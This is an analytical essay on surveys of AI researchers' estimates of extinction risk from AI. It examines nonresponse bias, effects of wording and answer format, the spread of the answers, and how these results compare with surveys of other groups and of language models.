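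The surveyors also looked up public information on random samples of 369 people who responded and 589 who did not, and found some large differences. People working in industry were 61 percent as common among respondents as among non-respondents, and women were 66 percent as common. Researchers with at least 1,000 citations were 69 percent as likely to reply as the average person contacted, which supports Mitchell's guess about senior people. By these figures, people outside industry were at least one and a half times as likely to reply as people in it, so a gap in willingness to reply of more than 1.4 to 1 is possible in this population.

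Most of these gaps have little effect on the results, because the groups gave similar answers. The median on the extinction questions was 5 percent in both industry and academia. Fifty-nine percent of respondents with at least 1,000 citations gave the extremely bad outcome a probability of 5 percent or more, against 58 percent of all respondents. Women expected less extreme outcomes, but they were only about a tenth of the people contacted. Even if they were 7 percent of respondents and 10 percent of the population, and none of them gave 5 percent or more, correcting the imbalance would lower the 58 percent only to 56. Correcting for region would tend to raise the estimates. People in Asia were 84 percent as likely to reply as the average, and respondents who had studied there had a median of 10 percent on the extinction questions, compared with 5 percent for Europe and North America.

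Answers varied more with time in the field than with citations. The share giving the extremely bad outcome at least a 5 percent chance was 54 percent among respondents with five or more years in their current field, 51 percent among those with ten or more, and 48 percent among those with twenty or more. The median for the longest-serving group is therefore below 5 percent. Grace and colleagues conclude that seniority had little effect, which is fair for citations but slightly understates the effect of years of experience. If veterans were also less likely to reply, the published figures are slightly too high.

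This comparison can detect a bias only if it correlates with gender, region, career stage, citations or type of employer. Two professors of the same age in the same department may look identical in public records even though one thinks AI could end humanity and the other thinks the idea is absurd. If worried researchers are more likely to reply than otherwise similar colleagues, the comparison will not show it.

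Grace's strongest check looks at people with little prior interest in the subject. The surveyors asked respondents how much thought they had given to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Only 10.3 percent chose "a great deal", defined as having a particular interest. Even if all of them gave the extremely bad outcome a probability of 5 percent or more, 53 percent of the other respondents did too. Grace then removes everyone who had given the matter even a moderate amount of thought. The rest had thought about it "a little" or "very little", meaning at most that it had come up in conversation a few times. Their median on the extinction questions was still 5 percent.

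This all but rules out activists or AI safety researchers as the source of the 5 percent median. Grace admits that safety researchers probably reply more often, and a handful wrote to make sure that colleagues had received an invitation. Removing them does not change the median. But respondents who had thought about the subject a lot or a great deal had a median of 9 percent, so if the survey attracted too many of them, the mean and the share giving at least 10 percent might be too high even though the median is not.

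The check also doesn't measure the views of people with little interest in the subject who didn't reply. Among researchers who have barely thought about it, those who feel vaguely uneasy about AI may be more willing to spend 15 minutes on a survey about its future than those who find the topic silly. Even a small difference could move the median.

There is very little direct evidence on why people refuse. In 2024 AI Impacts gave non-respondents a link for explaining their decision. Twelve people used it, and two said they refused partly to prevent consequences they expected from such research, such as support for slowing AI down. Grace suggests that opinion might account for something like 10 percent of refusals, but doubts that the figure is that high. If 10 percent of the 2023 non-respondents refused for such reasons and would all have put the extremely bad outcome below 5 percent, while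 the rest resembled respondents, the share giving it at least 5 percent would fall from 58 percent to 53, and the median would remain at 5. At two in twelve, about 17 percent, the share would fall just below half, but twelve volunteers are too few to show which rate is closer to the truth.

Together, the checks make it very hard to believe that willingness to reply differed threefold, and therefore that the surveys measure only the opinions of alarmed enthusiasts. But the checks don't rule out a 1.4-fold difference. A better test would be to raise the response rate sharply in a random part of the sample and see whether the answers change. Grace proposes something similar, paying some respondents much more than $50 and measuring the effect. Until someone does this, it is safer to say that the median AI researcher probably puts the risk at a few percent than to give the figure as 5%.

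### Similar questions put to other groups

Surveys of other groups show how much the choice of sample can change the results. In February 2026 the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a meeting of leading figures in AI safety and the study of existential risk, asked attendees for the probability of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100". Fifty-nine agreed to make their answers public. The table compares their answers with those of the 2023 researchers, the audience at a Harvard event in March 2026, and the language models of November 2026.

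| Group | Number answering | Median | Difference from the AI advances question |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | 1,321 | 5% | None |
| Summit attendees, 2026 | 59 | 25% | Any cause, not only AI, and a deadline of 2100 |
| Harvard audience, before the talk | 89 | 40–60% band | AI companies "largely unimpeded", and seven answer bands |
| Language models, 2026 | 241 | 10% | Same question, with requests for a range, a cause and an explanation |

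The summit median is five times the researchers' median. Selection is probably the main reason for the gap, although the question covers every cause of extinction and one attendee mentioned nuclear war. People seldom devote their careers to preventing a catastrophe they consider very unlikely, and the organisers invited people because they do that work. Even within this group, answers ranged from 5 to 95 percent. The summit median is a fair summary of what some of the people closest to the problem think, but it would be a badly misleading estimate of what AI researchers in general think.

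The Harvard audience had come to hear Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, speak about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. About 180 people attended and 129 completed the survey before the talk, a response rate of about 72 percent, nearly five times that of AI Impacts. The main analysis in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* covers the 89 who also completed it afterwards. Before the talk, their median answer was in the 40 to 60 percent band. A high response rate helps only if the people invited are the ones the survey is supposed to describe, and these respondents had all chosen to attend a talk on the subject.

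The changes in wording make it impossible to say how much of the gap is due to selection. Another question from the same event allows a cleaner comparison because other surveys used identical wording. It asked whether reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. Before the talk, 93 percent of the audience agreed, compared with 70 percent of American voters in a 2023 poll and about 40 percent of Harvard undergraduates in a 2024 survey. Opinions may have changed between those dates, but a year or two is unlikely to explain a gap of more than 50 points between two groups connected with the same university.

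The language models had the highest response rate. For *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Julian Kauk sent them 3,330 requests and got valid answers to 97 percent. The middle 90 percent of the models' estimates lay between 3.5 and 15.8 percent, compared with 0 to 70 percent for the researchers'. Models released from March 2026 onwards agreed more closely with one another than older ones did, but their estimates were no higher.

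But much of this agreement probably comes from shared training data, and 18 percent of the models' explanations mentioned surveys, experts, forecasters or the like. The researchers' median answer to the question Kauk used was 5 percent, so the models are not simply repeating it. However, 10 percent is the median on the control question and the figure in the popular claim about half of AI researchers, so the models could have picked it up from either.

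Two of the results may reflect more than repetition. More expensive models, which tend to be more capable, gave higher estimates, from about 7 percent for the cheapest to 13 percent for the most expensive. Longer reasoning barely changed the estimates but raised the upper end of the range the models gave as plausible. Kauk suggests that more capable models might be drawing on some knowledge of what they can do, but adds that the data do not show this. The study does establish what number a person is likely to get by asking a current model this question. A developer could test where the number comes from by training a model on text without the published estimates and checking whether it still answers 10 percent.

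## How wording and format change the answers

Even if every AI researcher answered a survey, the results would depend on how the surveyors asked the questions. The AI Impacts surveys randomly assigned respondents to different versions of questions, which makes part of this effect measurable. If two large random groups see different versions and give clearly different answers, the cause is the wording rather than who was in each group.

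### Tasks, occupations and dates

In 2023 Grace and colleagues asked in two ways when machines will be able to do all human work. One question was about high-level machine intelligence, defined by tasks. The other was about "full automation of labor", the point at which machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. The respondents' combined forecasts gave a 50 percent chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2047 and of full automation by 2116, 69 years later, even though occupations consist of tasks and one would therefore expect full automation to be feasible no later than high-level machine intelligence. Earlier surveys also found large gaps, of about 75 years in 2016 and 104 years in 2022.

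Grace and colleagues say they do not know why the answers differ. Only the question about tasks told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The question about all occupations came at the end of a series. Respondents first estimated when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, then named a job they expected to be among the last automated. They most often chose jobs in computing and mathematics, followed by jobs in the sciences. Someone who has just thought about why machines won't soon do work like their own may well give a later date than someone who considers "every task" in the abstract.

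The answer format also affects the forecasts. The forecast was 17 years to high-level machine intelligence among respondents who named dates and 34 years among those who gave probabilities for fixed dates. Asking about fixed dates also produced later forecasts in 2016 and 2022. A person might say "15 years" when asked for a date, but give only a 40 percent chance when asked about the next 20 years, because 40 feels cautious. Nobody knows which format is more accurate, so the surveyors combine the two sets of answers to get the published date of 2047.

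The answer format can also change the gap between the mean and the median. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) asked AI researchers to predict their colleagues' views on when AI might have experiences of its own. Among the 248 who answered with a year, the median was about 2050 and the mean was 2074, because a few people can name a year centuries away. Percentages stop at 100, so no answer can raise their average that far.

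None of this directly concerns extinction, but Grace and colleagues accept that if seemingly unimportant changes in wording greatly change the answers, even a large group's combined answer is not an accurate guide.

### When the part seems likelier than the whole

The extinction questions present a similar puzzle. The median answer was 10 percent for the question about loss of control, but only 5 percent for the broader question about AI advances. Loss of control is one way AI advances could lead to catastrophe, so a person who gave both answers would be contradicting themselves.

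No respondent saw both questions, so the survey does not show that any individual did this. But respondents were assigned to the groups at random, so if everyone read the questions as intended and answered coherently, the control group's answers should have been the same as the other group's or lower, apart from chance differences.

The median jumped mostly because respondents favor round numbers. The shares answering 10 percent or more differed by only four points, which chance alone could produce between groups of this size.

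The difference between the means is harder to attribute to chance. Grace and colleagues report a standard deviation (a measure of how widely the answers vary) of 23 points for the AI advances question and 26 for the control question. Dividing each by the square root of the number of answers gives the standard error, the typical random error in the mean. It is 0.6 points for the AI advances question, which had 1,321 answers, and 1.0 for the control question, which had 661. The standard error of the difference between the means is √(0.6² + 1.0²), or about 1.2 points. The control question's mean is 3.2 points higher, and chance would produce a difference that large less than 1% of the time. The 2022 difference was 4.8 points in the same direction, but the groups were so small that chance could have produced it. The narrower wording therefore probably raises the answers, by roughly 1 to 5 points.

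One possible reason is the conjunction fallacy, in which people judge a specific account of how something could happen to be more probable than the event alone. The control question names a cause, "inability to control", while the question about "future AI advances" leaves respondents to imagine one.

The grammar of the question may also explain the discrepancy. It asks for the probability of "human inability to control future advanced AI systems causing" a catastrophe. A hurried reader could take the inability as given and estimate only how likely it is to cause a catastrophe. On that reading, 10 percent doesn't contradict 5 percent. AI Impacts could test this by putting both questions to the same people and asking anyone with inconsistent answers to explain them.

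The 100-year deadline had a more sensible effect, lowering the mean from 16.2 to 14.4 percent. The mean should fall when a deadline is added, and only slightly if respondents expect most of the danger to come within a century.

The largest difference is between the extinction questions and the general impact question, which the same people answered. Their answers averaged between 16 and 17 percent across the three extinction questions, but only 9 percent for the extremely bad outcome on the general impact question. About a quarter of respondents gave at least 19 percent on the AI advances question, while only a tenth gave 25 percent or more on the general impact question. The five-outcome format probably restrained the high answers, since someone who would type 30 into a single box may hesitate when they also have to assign percentages to four other outcomes. The median was 5 percent on both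 the AI advances question and the general impact question, so comparing only medians can miss a format effect that nearly doubles the mean.

### From 2 percent to 1 in 30 million

Ezra Karger, research director of the Forecasting Research Institute, and colleagues report a far larger effect among members of the public in *Forecasting Existential Risks* (2023). They asked 912 college graduates, recruited through the online platform Prolific, how likely various disasters were by 2100. The median answer for extinction caused by AI was 2 percent, close to the 3 percent that AI experts gave in the forecasting tournament at the centre of the study.

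In a follow-up survey, the researchers showed people from the same sample ten examples of events with known odds, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), dying from lightning in one's lifetime (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming president of the United States (1 in 10 million). The participants then answered again by completing the phrase "a 1-in-X chance" with a number for X.

| Risk by 2100 | Median as a percentage | Median as odds, after the examples | Size of the drop |
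|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction caused by AI | 2% | 1 in 30 million | 600,000 times lower |
| Extinction from any cause | 5% | 1 in 15 million | 750,000 times lower |

The researchers went back to the people they had already surveyed, so differences between two unrelated samples cannot explain the drop. But the experiment changed both the examples and the answer format, so it cannot show how much each contributed. A reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* proposed testing the two changes separately. Some participants would see the rare events written as percentages, such as 0.0003 percent for lightning. Others would see odds for common events only, such as 1 in 6 for rolling a five.

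In a 2024 80,000 Hours podcast interview, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger says that when the researchers removed the rarest examples from the list, several participants chose the lowest number still on it. They seem to have used the list as a ranking and to have meant "as unlikely as anything here", so their exact figure depended on which examples the researchers picked. The 1 in 30 million figure may be no closer to a settled belief than the 2 percent figure was.

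The "1 in X" format also causes errors. According to *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023), people comparing 1 in 500 with 1 in 700 may think 1 in 700 is the greater risk because 700 is the larger number. The paper advises communicators not to make readers compare figures in this form, but the ten examples required such comparisons. Percentages have a different weakness, since any risk below 1 percent needs decimals.

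There is also a general reason to distrust very small probabilities, which Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, set out using risk estimates for the Large Hadron Collider. An expert's calculation gives the probability of a disaster only if the argument behind it is sound. The full probability has two parts:

P(disaster) = P(disaster | sound) × P(sound) + P(disaster | flawed) × P(flawed)

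Suppose an argument puts the risk of extinction at 1 in 30 million, but there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the argument is flawed, and a 1 percent chance of extinction if it is. The possibility of a flaw alone then adds a risk of 1 in 100,000, which is 300 times the original estimate. Hardly anyone in an online survey can have had an argument about AI reliable enough to justify 1 in 30 million, which is a good reason not to take that figure literally. This does not support 2 percent either, because the result depends on how likely extinction would be if the argument failed, and people disagree about that as much as about the original question.

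Examples can improve a guess and do not always lower it. During the interview, Karger asked the host, Luisa Rodriguez, for the chance that a person in the United States would die from a bee or wasp sting. Rodriguez guessed less than one in a million, but raised this to 1 in 70,000 after hearing the figure for lightning. Karger put the right answer at about 1 in 50,000. Unlike guesses about extinction, guesses about stings can be checked against death records. Karger does not yet know whether examples help on average.

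### Does "5 percent" just mean "small"?

The experiment supports the objection to the AI Impacts figures that people who seldom deal with small probabilities may write "5 percent" as a polite way of saying that a risk is small but not absurd. Karger gives the example of Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, who was asked on a New York Times podcast for the probability that AI would cause human extinction. In Karger's retelling, Khan said she was optimistic, declined to say zero and settled on "maybe like 15%".

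AI researchers work with probabilities more than most people do, but their training doesn't rule out such mistakes. In the 2023 survey, about 200 of the 2,752 people who answered questions about dates gave at least one set of probabilities that fell as the time allowed increased. Those probabilities can't be right, because anything that happens within 10 years also happens within 20. The surveyors discarded those answers. Grace and colleagues accept that an effect like Karger's "might apply to our participants", though they expect quantitative training and knowledge of AI to weaken it.

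In the AI Impacts FAQ, Grace gives several reasons to doubt that respondents seriously overstate small probabilities. She argues that someone who means one in a million and feels obliged to enter a whole number would enter 0 or 1, not 5. This is a good argument against rounding as the explanation, and respondents didn't have to use whole numbers anyway, since they could type any number from 0 to 100. The argument is weaker if people use "5 percent" as a figure of speech for a small chance. Someone who thinks that 0 sounds arrogant and 1 sounds dismissive may choose 5 without calculating anything.

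The median would fall below 5 percent if a fairly small share of respondents gave answers of 5 percent or slightly more when they meant a tiny chance. On the general impact question, 58 percent of respondents gave the extremely bad outcome at least a 5 percent chance, and 20 percent gave it between 5 and just under 10 percent. If two-fifths of that 20 percent meant a tiny chance, the share at 5 percent or more would fall to 50 percent, and any further drop would put the median below 5 percent.

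Grace's argument from the higher answers is stronger. If 5 percent really means less than 1, she asks, does 10 percent mean less than 2, and what does 50 percent mean? It would also be odd if many researchers sincerely put the risk above 10 percent but hardly any put it near 5. The survey results support her argument. On the AI advances question, 47 percent of respondents answered 10 percent or more. Changing every lower answer to zero would leave that share unchanged and reduce the mean from 16.2 percent to no less than about 11.

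The objection can also apply to some of the higher answers. Khan's "15%" was meant to be reassuring, and people sometimes say "fifty-fifty" when they have no idea. But it is hard to believe that nearly half of a group of published AI researchers chose 10 percent or more to mean one in a million. The objection is stronger against the claim that the typical researcher's estimate is 5 percent than against the claim that many researchers see a substantial risk.

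Grace also points to respondents who had thought a lot about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. If "5 percent" were just a careless way of saying "tiny", these people should have given much lower answers. Their median on the extinction questions was 9 percent, against 5 percent for those who had thought little about the subject. Both groups had a median of 5 percent on the general impact question, so the safest reading is that more thought did not go with lower estimates.

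This comparison is weaker evidence than it seems. Grace and colleagues warn that people may think about a subject because it already worries them, and in that case the thinking does not test the worry. Researchers may also think about AI for years without practising how to tell a probability of 1 in 1,000 from 1 in a million. The comparison makes it less likely that the estimates would fall sharply on reflection, but it does not show what researchers would say after seeing Karger's list.

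Grace also points out that even if prompting did lower researchers' answers, the lower answers would not necessarily be better. The participants who picked the lowest number on the list illustrate this. But it does not make the original figures reliable. If an estimate can fall by a factor of several hundred thousand when the format changes, the person who gave it probably had no definite number in mind.

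### No test yet on AI researchers

As far as Grace knew in October 2025, researchers had observed the effect only once. This is a reason for caution, but it would be a stronger one if several teams had tried and failed to repeat the result. In September 2024 Karger said that the Forecasting Research Institute had not yet tried the list on AI experts or on superforecasters, people with a measured record of unusually accurate short-term forecasts. As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published such a test on AI researchers or another technically trained group.

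Karger described a larger experiment, led by Pavel Atanasov, on how best to ask for low probabilities. It can use questions with known answers, such as the risk of death from lightning, to check which format gets the most accurate answers. With a few hundred participants so far, some formats were producing more accurate forecasts than others. The March 2026 Harvard survey in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reworded the AI advances question, but nobody at the event was asked the original version, so the survey can't show what effect the new wording had.

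In a comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement, one of its employees predicted that the effect would be weaker among the tournament's participants, because most of the experts already had considered views and superforecasters are more fluent in probability. This is plausible, but another commenter replied that a much weaker effect could still be enormous. If AI researchers' answers fell by a factor of only 1,000, a median of 5 percent would become 1 in 20,000.

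Nobody yet knows whether the 5 percent median depends on asking for a percentage. AI Impacts is well placed to find out, because its survey software already assigns versions of a question at random. It could ask one group for a percentage and another for odds, and ask two more groups the same questions after showing them a list of examples.

### Which findings survive rewording

The majority in favour of giving AI safety research a higher priority is among the most robust results. In 2023, half of the 1,329 people who answered that question saw an extra example of such research, about reducing bias in AI models, but the addition made no detectable difference. Forecast dates also moved earlier between 2022 and 2023 under both wordings, by 13 years for high-level machine intelligence and 48 years for full automation, though the two dates remained decades apart.

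In all four versions of the question, at least half of respondents put the probability of extinction at 5 percent or more, and 38 to 51 percent put it at 10 percent or more. The mean is much less stable, ranging from 9 to 19.4 percent. The difference between a median of 5 percent and one of 10 percent is weak evidence about the danger of losing control of AI in particular.

But all four versions asked for percentages. Anyone quoting the 5 percent median should therefore describe it as the typical answer when surveyors ask for a percentage, not as a fixed belief that would emerge however the question was asked.

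## How far apart the answers lie

Suppose ten people put the risk of an AI catastrophe at 0, 0, 1, 2, 5, 5, 10, 20, 40 and 80 percent, and ten others put it at 3, 4, 4, 5, 5, 5, 5, 6, 6 and 7 percent. Both groups have a median of 5, so anyone who heard only the median would think they held the same view. The second group could sign a joint statement putting the risk at about 5 percent, since everyone in it is within 2 percentage points of that figure. The first group could agree on almost no numerical estimate, because two of its members rule out a catastrophe and one thinks it very likely.

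The first group's mean is 16.3 percent and the second's is 5. The researchers' answers to the AI advances question, with a median of 5 and a mean of 16.2, look much more like the first group's. But distinguishing a group like the first from a near-consensus with a few dissenters requires the spread of the answers, because both can have about the same median and mean. If eight people answered 5 percent and two answered 60, for example, the median would be 5 and the mean 16.

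### The spread of the real answers

In their preprint, Grace and colleagues report the interquartile range for each extinction question. When the answers are put in order from lowest to highest, the lower quartile is the answer a quarter of the way up, the upper quartile is the answer three quarters of the way up, and the interquartile range is the distance between them. It was 19 points on the AI advances question. Since the median is 5, the lower quartile must be between 0 and 5, and the upper quartile between 19 and 24. Respondents tend to give round numbers, so the quartiles are very probably 1 and 20. The first invented group has the same quartiles, if one takes the middle answer in each half of the list. In the group with two dissenters, the interquartile range would be zero.

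The same reasoning gives likely quartiles for the other two questions.

| Question | Median | Interquartile range | Likely quartiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI advances question | 5% | 19 points | 1% and 20% |
| Control question | 10% | 29 points | 1% and 30% |
| 100-year question | 5% | 19.9 points | 0.1% and 20% |

On the 100-year question, about a quarter of respondents seem to have put the risk at one in a thousand or less, and another quarter at one in five or more. Every estimate in the second group is at least 200 times as high as any in the first.

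Grace and colleagues do not give the share of answers above 50 percent, but other figures set limits on it. Kauk's study of language models put the middle 90 percent of the researchers' answers to the AI advances question between 0 and 70 percent, so about one respondent in twenty answered 70 or more. The upper quartile is well below 50, so at most a quarter answered more than 50. On the general impact question, one in ten gave the extremely bad outcome a probability of at least 25 percent, so at most one in ten gave it more than 50.

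At the low end, Kauk's range implies that at least one respondent in twenty answered zero on the AI advances question. If the lower quartile is 1, no more than a quarter did. On the general impact question, 64 percent gave both the extremely good and the extremely bad outcome a nonzero probability, so at most 36 percent gave the extremely bad outcome zero. Some of these zeros may not mean "impossible". In AI Impacts' FAQ, Grace says she would not be surprised if many answers of 0 and 1 percent stood for tiny fractions of a percent.

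The interquartile range of answers to the AI advances question was 19 points in both 2022 and 2023, even though almost nine times as many people answered it in 2023. On the control question, the range was 29 points in both years. If researchers had been converging on a shared estimate during a year of intense public argument about AI, these ranges should have shrunk.

However, AI Impacts found few respondents who were confident of either a good or a bad outcome, and those with high hopes usually had serious fears too. Among respondents who thought bad outcomes more likely than good ones, 59 percent still gave the extremely good outcome at least a 5 percent chance. Much of the disagreement is therefore about the probabilities of outcomes that most respondents consider possible. This makes it less like a dispute over whether to accept a theory, but the estimates are still far apart.

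### Probabilities turned into yes-or-no answers

The table turns the probabilities into four statements that a respondent either accepts or rejects, so that the results can be compared with the 97 percent climate figure. "Disaster" means the outcome each question describes. Where the exact share of respondents is unknown, the table gives the limits worked out above.

| Statement | Accept it, by the general impact question | Accept it, by the AI advances question |
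|---|---|---|
| The chance of disaster is above zero | At least 64% | About 75 to 95% |
| The chance is at least 5 percent | 58% | At least 50% |
| The chance is at least 10 percent | 38% | 47% |
| Disaster is more likely than not | Less than 10% | About 5 to 25% |

The third statement gets its highest share on the control question, where 51 percent accept it. No share in the table reaches 97 percent. Even the first statement falls short on the AI advances question, although it might reach 97 percent if everyone who answered zero but meant "almost zero" had typed a tiny fraction instead. Agreement on that statement would still mean very little, because a person who puts the risk at one in a billion also accepts it.

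The opposite of the last statement comes closest to 97 percent. On the general impact question, at least nine respondents in ten thought the extremely bad outcome less likely than not. These answers therefore support the claim "AI researchers agree that AI will probably not destroy humanity" better than any of the alarming versions. But that claim would also mislead, because a researcher who sees a 20 percent chance of extinction would agree that AI will probably not destroy humanity, and most people would call that researcher extremely worried.

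### Where respondents agreed more

Respondents came closer to agreement on whether society should give AI safety research a higher priority. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) reports that, of 1,329 answers, 34 percent were "much more", 36 percent "more", 22 percent "about the same" and 8 percent "less" or "much less". In total, 70 percent wanted a higher priority and 92 percent wanted at least the current one, which is about as close to unanimity as the survey gets on a policy question.

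Respondents do agree, but about AI safety research in general rather than extinction. The question defined AI safety research as work aimed mainly at minimizing the potential risks of AI systems. Its examples included research on long-term existential risks, but also making algorithms easier for people to interpret and policy research on how to maximize AI's public benefits. A respondent who thinks extinction is impossible but worries about unreliable software in hospitals could consistently answer "much more".

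Other questions that produced large majorities were also not about extinction. Grace and colleagues report that 86 percent thought the spread of false information, for example through deepfakes, deserved substantial or extreme concern. Eighty-two percent thought it likely or very likely that at least some leading AI systems in 2043 would find unexpected ways to achieve goals, and 81 percent thought it likely or very likely that some would be able to talk like a human expert on most topics.

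Agreement was weaker on the steps that might lead from such systems to a catastrophe. Of the eleven traits the surveyors asked about, "take actions to attain power" was the only one to which the median respondent gave less than an even chance, and Grace and colleagues found no consensus on it. Of these traits, it matters most to a prominent argument for extinction risk, in which AI systems seek power because power helps with almost any goal.

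Another such step is the "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems do nearly all research, including research on AI, and technological progress becomes more than ten times faster within five years. The surveyors asked 299 people how likely this argument was to be broadly correct. According to AI Impacts, 9 percent chose "quite likely", 20 percent "likely", 24 percent "about even chance", 24 percent "unlikely" and 23 percent "quite unlikely". The median answer was "about even chance", which might again suggest a shared view, but three-quarters of the respondents chose something else.

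Later interviews also found researchers agreeing that a danger is serious while disagreeing about most of what they would need to know to estimate it. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Twenty of them named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The participants disagreed about when it might happen and how to govern it, and the academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than the researchers at leading AI companies. The study can't show how common either view is, because it covered only 25 people, chosen for their prominence.

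### Slower or faster, and who misunderstands

Respondents disagreed most clearly about the speed of AI progress. The surveyors asked 675 people what rate of global AI progress over the next five years would make them feel most optimistic for humanity's future. About 5 percent chose "much slower", 30 percent "somewhat slower", 27 percent the current speed, 23 percent "somewhat faster", and 16 percent "much faster".

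Campaigners on either side could claim a majority from these answers by counting the respondents who preferred the current speed. Counted that way, 62 percent did not want progress to speed up, and 65 percent did not want it to slow down. Both figures are accurate, but the two sides were almost the same size, with about 38 percent wanting faster progress and 35 percent wanting slower progress.

Opinion may have moved since then. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports a newer survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI systems. In 2023, only 35 percent preferred slower progress. Some of the difference could come from how the questions were worded, since a person may be most optimistic about fast progress in AI generally and still want the leading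 companies to slow down.

Of the 671 respondents, 55 percent attributed people's concerns about AI largely or almost entirely to misunderstanding, down slightly from 59 percent in 2022. That looks like the opposite of a warning from experts, and anyone who quotes the extinction figures should be willing to quote it too. Another 29 percent said "somewhat", and about 17 percent said "not much" or "hardly at all".

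The question did not specify whose concerns it meant, or which ones, so it is hard to know what these respondents were dismissing. Grace and colleagues suggest that the answers may reflect a belief that the public misunderstands AI. One researcher might have been dismissing films about robots that become conscious and hate people, while still worrying about systems that pursue badly chosen goals. Another might have been dismissing the arguments that lead people to fear extinction. The result is therefore weak evidence about how likely researchers think extinction is, though it is good evidence that many of them think poorly of the public debate.

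### Disagreement as evidence

Grace argues that the surveys refute the belief that nobody in AI worries about existential risk. The computer scientist Oren Etzioni expressed a similar belief in the title of a 2016 article, *No, the Experts Don't Think Superintelligent AI is a Threat to Humanity*. Grace's argument holds even if many researchers answered zero, because it requires only that some are worried. On the AI advances question alone, about 620 researchers put the risk at 10 percent or more.

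This argument works, but it applies equally to low estimates. If the lower quartile is 1 percent, then about 330 people who answered the same question put the risk at 1 percent or less. Their answers and those of the other 620 refute both the claim that everyone who understands AI is frightened of it and the claim that nobody is.

It is also much harder to believe now than in 2016 that no expert is worried. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, quotes the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano as seeing a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". Public statements already show that prominent people in the field are alarmed. The surveys are still useful as evidence that the alarm is not confined to a few famous people, because most of their respondents are not famous.

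Grace and colleagues argue in their preprint that the spread rules out strong evidence, understood by all experts, that a catastrophe is either certain or implausible, since such evidence would have brought the answers closer together. There could still be strong evidence that most researchers have not examined. They may disagree because they have studied the evidence and found it inconclusive, or because most of them have never studied it. The second explanation is at least as plausible, since only about a tenth of respondents had given a great deal of thought to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Either way, the spread is a reason to investigate the danger, as Grace and colleagues recommend, but not to adopt any particular number.

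The spread also makes individual answers unreliable. Suppose the best estimate from today's evidence is 1 percent. Then the 47 percent of respondents who wrote 10 percent or more were too high by a factor of at least ten. If the best estimate is 20 percent, the half who wrote 5 percent or less were too low by a factor of at least four. Grace accepts that when predictions vary this much, the individual experts must be fairly inaccurate on average. She adds that their combined judgement might still be good, which could happen if overestimates and underestimates roughly cancel out. The average would then be useful to a government, but it would not show that the experts agree.

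## What surveys with other questions found

AI Impacts asked researchers for probabilities and got widely varying answers. In the summer of 2024, a team at University College London (UCL) asked AI researchers an open-ended question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan et al., 2026) reports that only 3.4 percent of the answers named existential risk. Responsible AI UK titled its article about the survey *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI? Our survey suggests not*. The UCL result is compatible with the 5 percent median from AI Impacts, because a researcher can assign extinction a 5 percent probability and still worry most about something else.

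### What researchers worry about most

The UCL team found researchers to survey through arXiv, a website where researchers post papers, often before journal review. The team identified 165,226 authors from 43,325 papers posted in four AI-related categories between January 2020 and February 2024. It invited a random 99,516 of them, sent two reminders and paid nobody. People started 7,595 surveys and finished 5,318, and the team analysed 4,260. The paper reports a response rate of 7.6 percent, which counts everyone who started. The rate is 5.3 percent if only finished surveys count and 4.3 percent if only analysed ones do.

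The free-text box drew 3,718 answers, which the team sorted by hand into about 50 categories, assigning up to three to each answer. Malicious use came first at 10.6 percent, followed by misuse (9.9), misinformation (8.8) and jobs (7.1). Existential risk came sixteenth, with roughly 126 answers. Even the most common worry appeared in only about a tenth of the answers, so a low share is weak evidence of how many people take a danger seriously. Respondents who didn't mention jobs, for example, may still expect AI to affect employment.

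The result also depends on how the team separated the categories. Several other categories contain worries close to the ones AI Impacts asks about. In the examples below, AGI stands for artificial general intelligence. The survey didn't define the term, which usually means AI that can do most mental work at least as well as people.

| Category | Share of answers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment and control | 4.0% | Using AI for high-stakes decisions without knowing that it is aligned with human interests |
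| Existential risk | 3.4% | "Rogue AI taking over, human extinction" |
| Advanced AI | 2.0% | "I think the most interesting one is AGI" |
| Safety | 1.6% | "AGI is approaching but we are not ready in terms of safety" |
| Disempowerment | 1.0% | Humans eventually losing power to more capable AI systems |

The AI Impacts extinction questions include permanent disempowerment, so a fair comparison would count at least some of that last 1 percent. All five categories together come to 12 percent, or less if some answers fall into more than one. A fear that terrorists will use AI to design a plague might also count as malicious use. But no reasonable regrouping makes existential risk the main worry of most respondents.

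### A 5 percent risk and a greater worry

A researcher might think there is a 5 percent chance that AI will cause human extinction, and be nearly certain that AI is already spreading many false stories during elections. This researcher would answer "5 percent" when asked for the probability of extinction, but "misinformation" when asked for their single greatest worry.

Suppose that 100 researchers all put extinction at 5 percent, but only three of them worry about it more than anything else. A survey like AI Impacts' would report a median of 5 percent, a survey like UCL's would report that 3 percent named existential risk, and both would be correct. The real AI Impacts respondents showed a similar pattern in 2023. Their median for catastrophe was 5 or 10 percent, and 86 percent of those asked thought false information deserved substantial or extreme concern.

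Conversely, someone who puts the chance of extinction at 1 in 1,000 may still worry about it most, because it would be so much worse than anything else on the list. So the share of respondents who name extinction as their greatest worry can't be converted into a probability of extinction, or vice versa.

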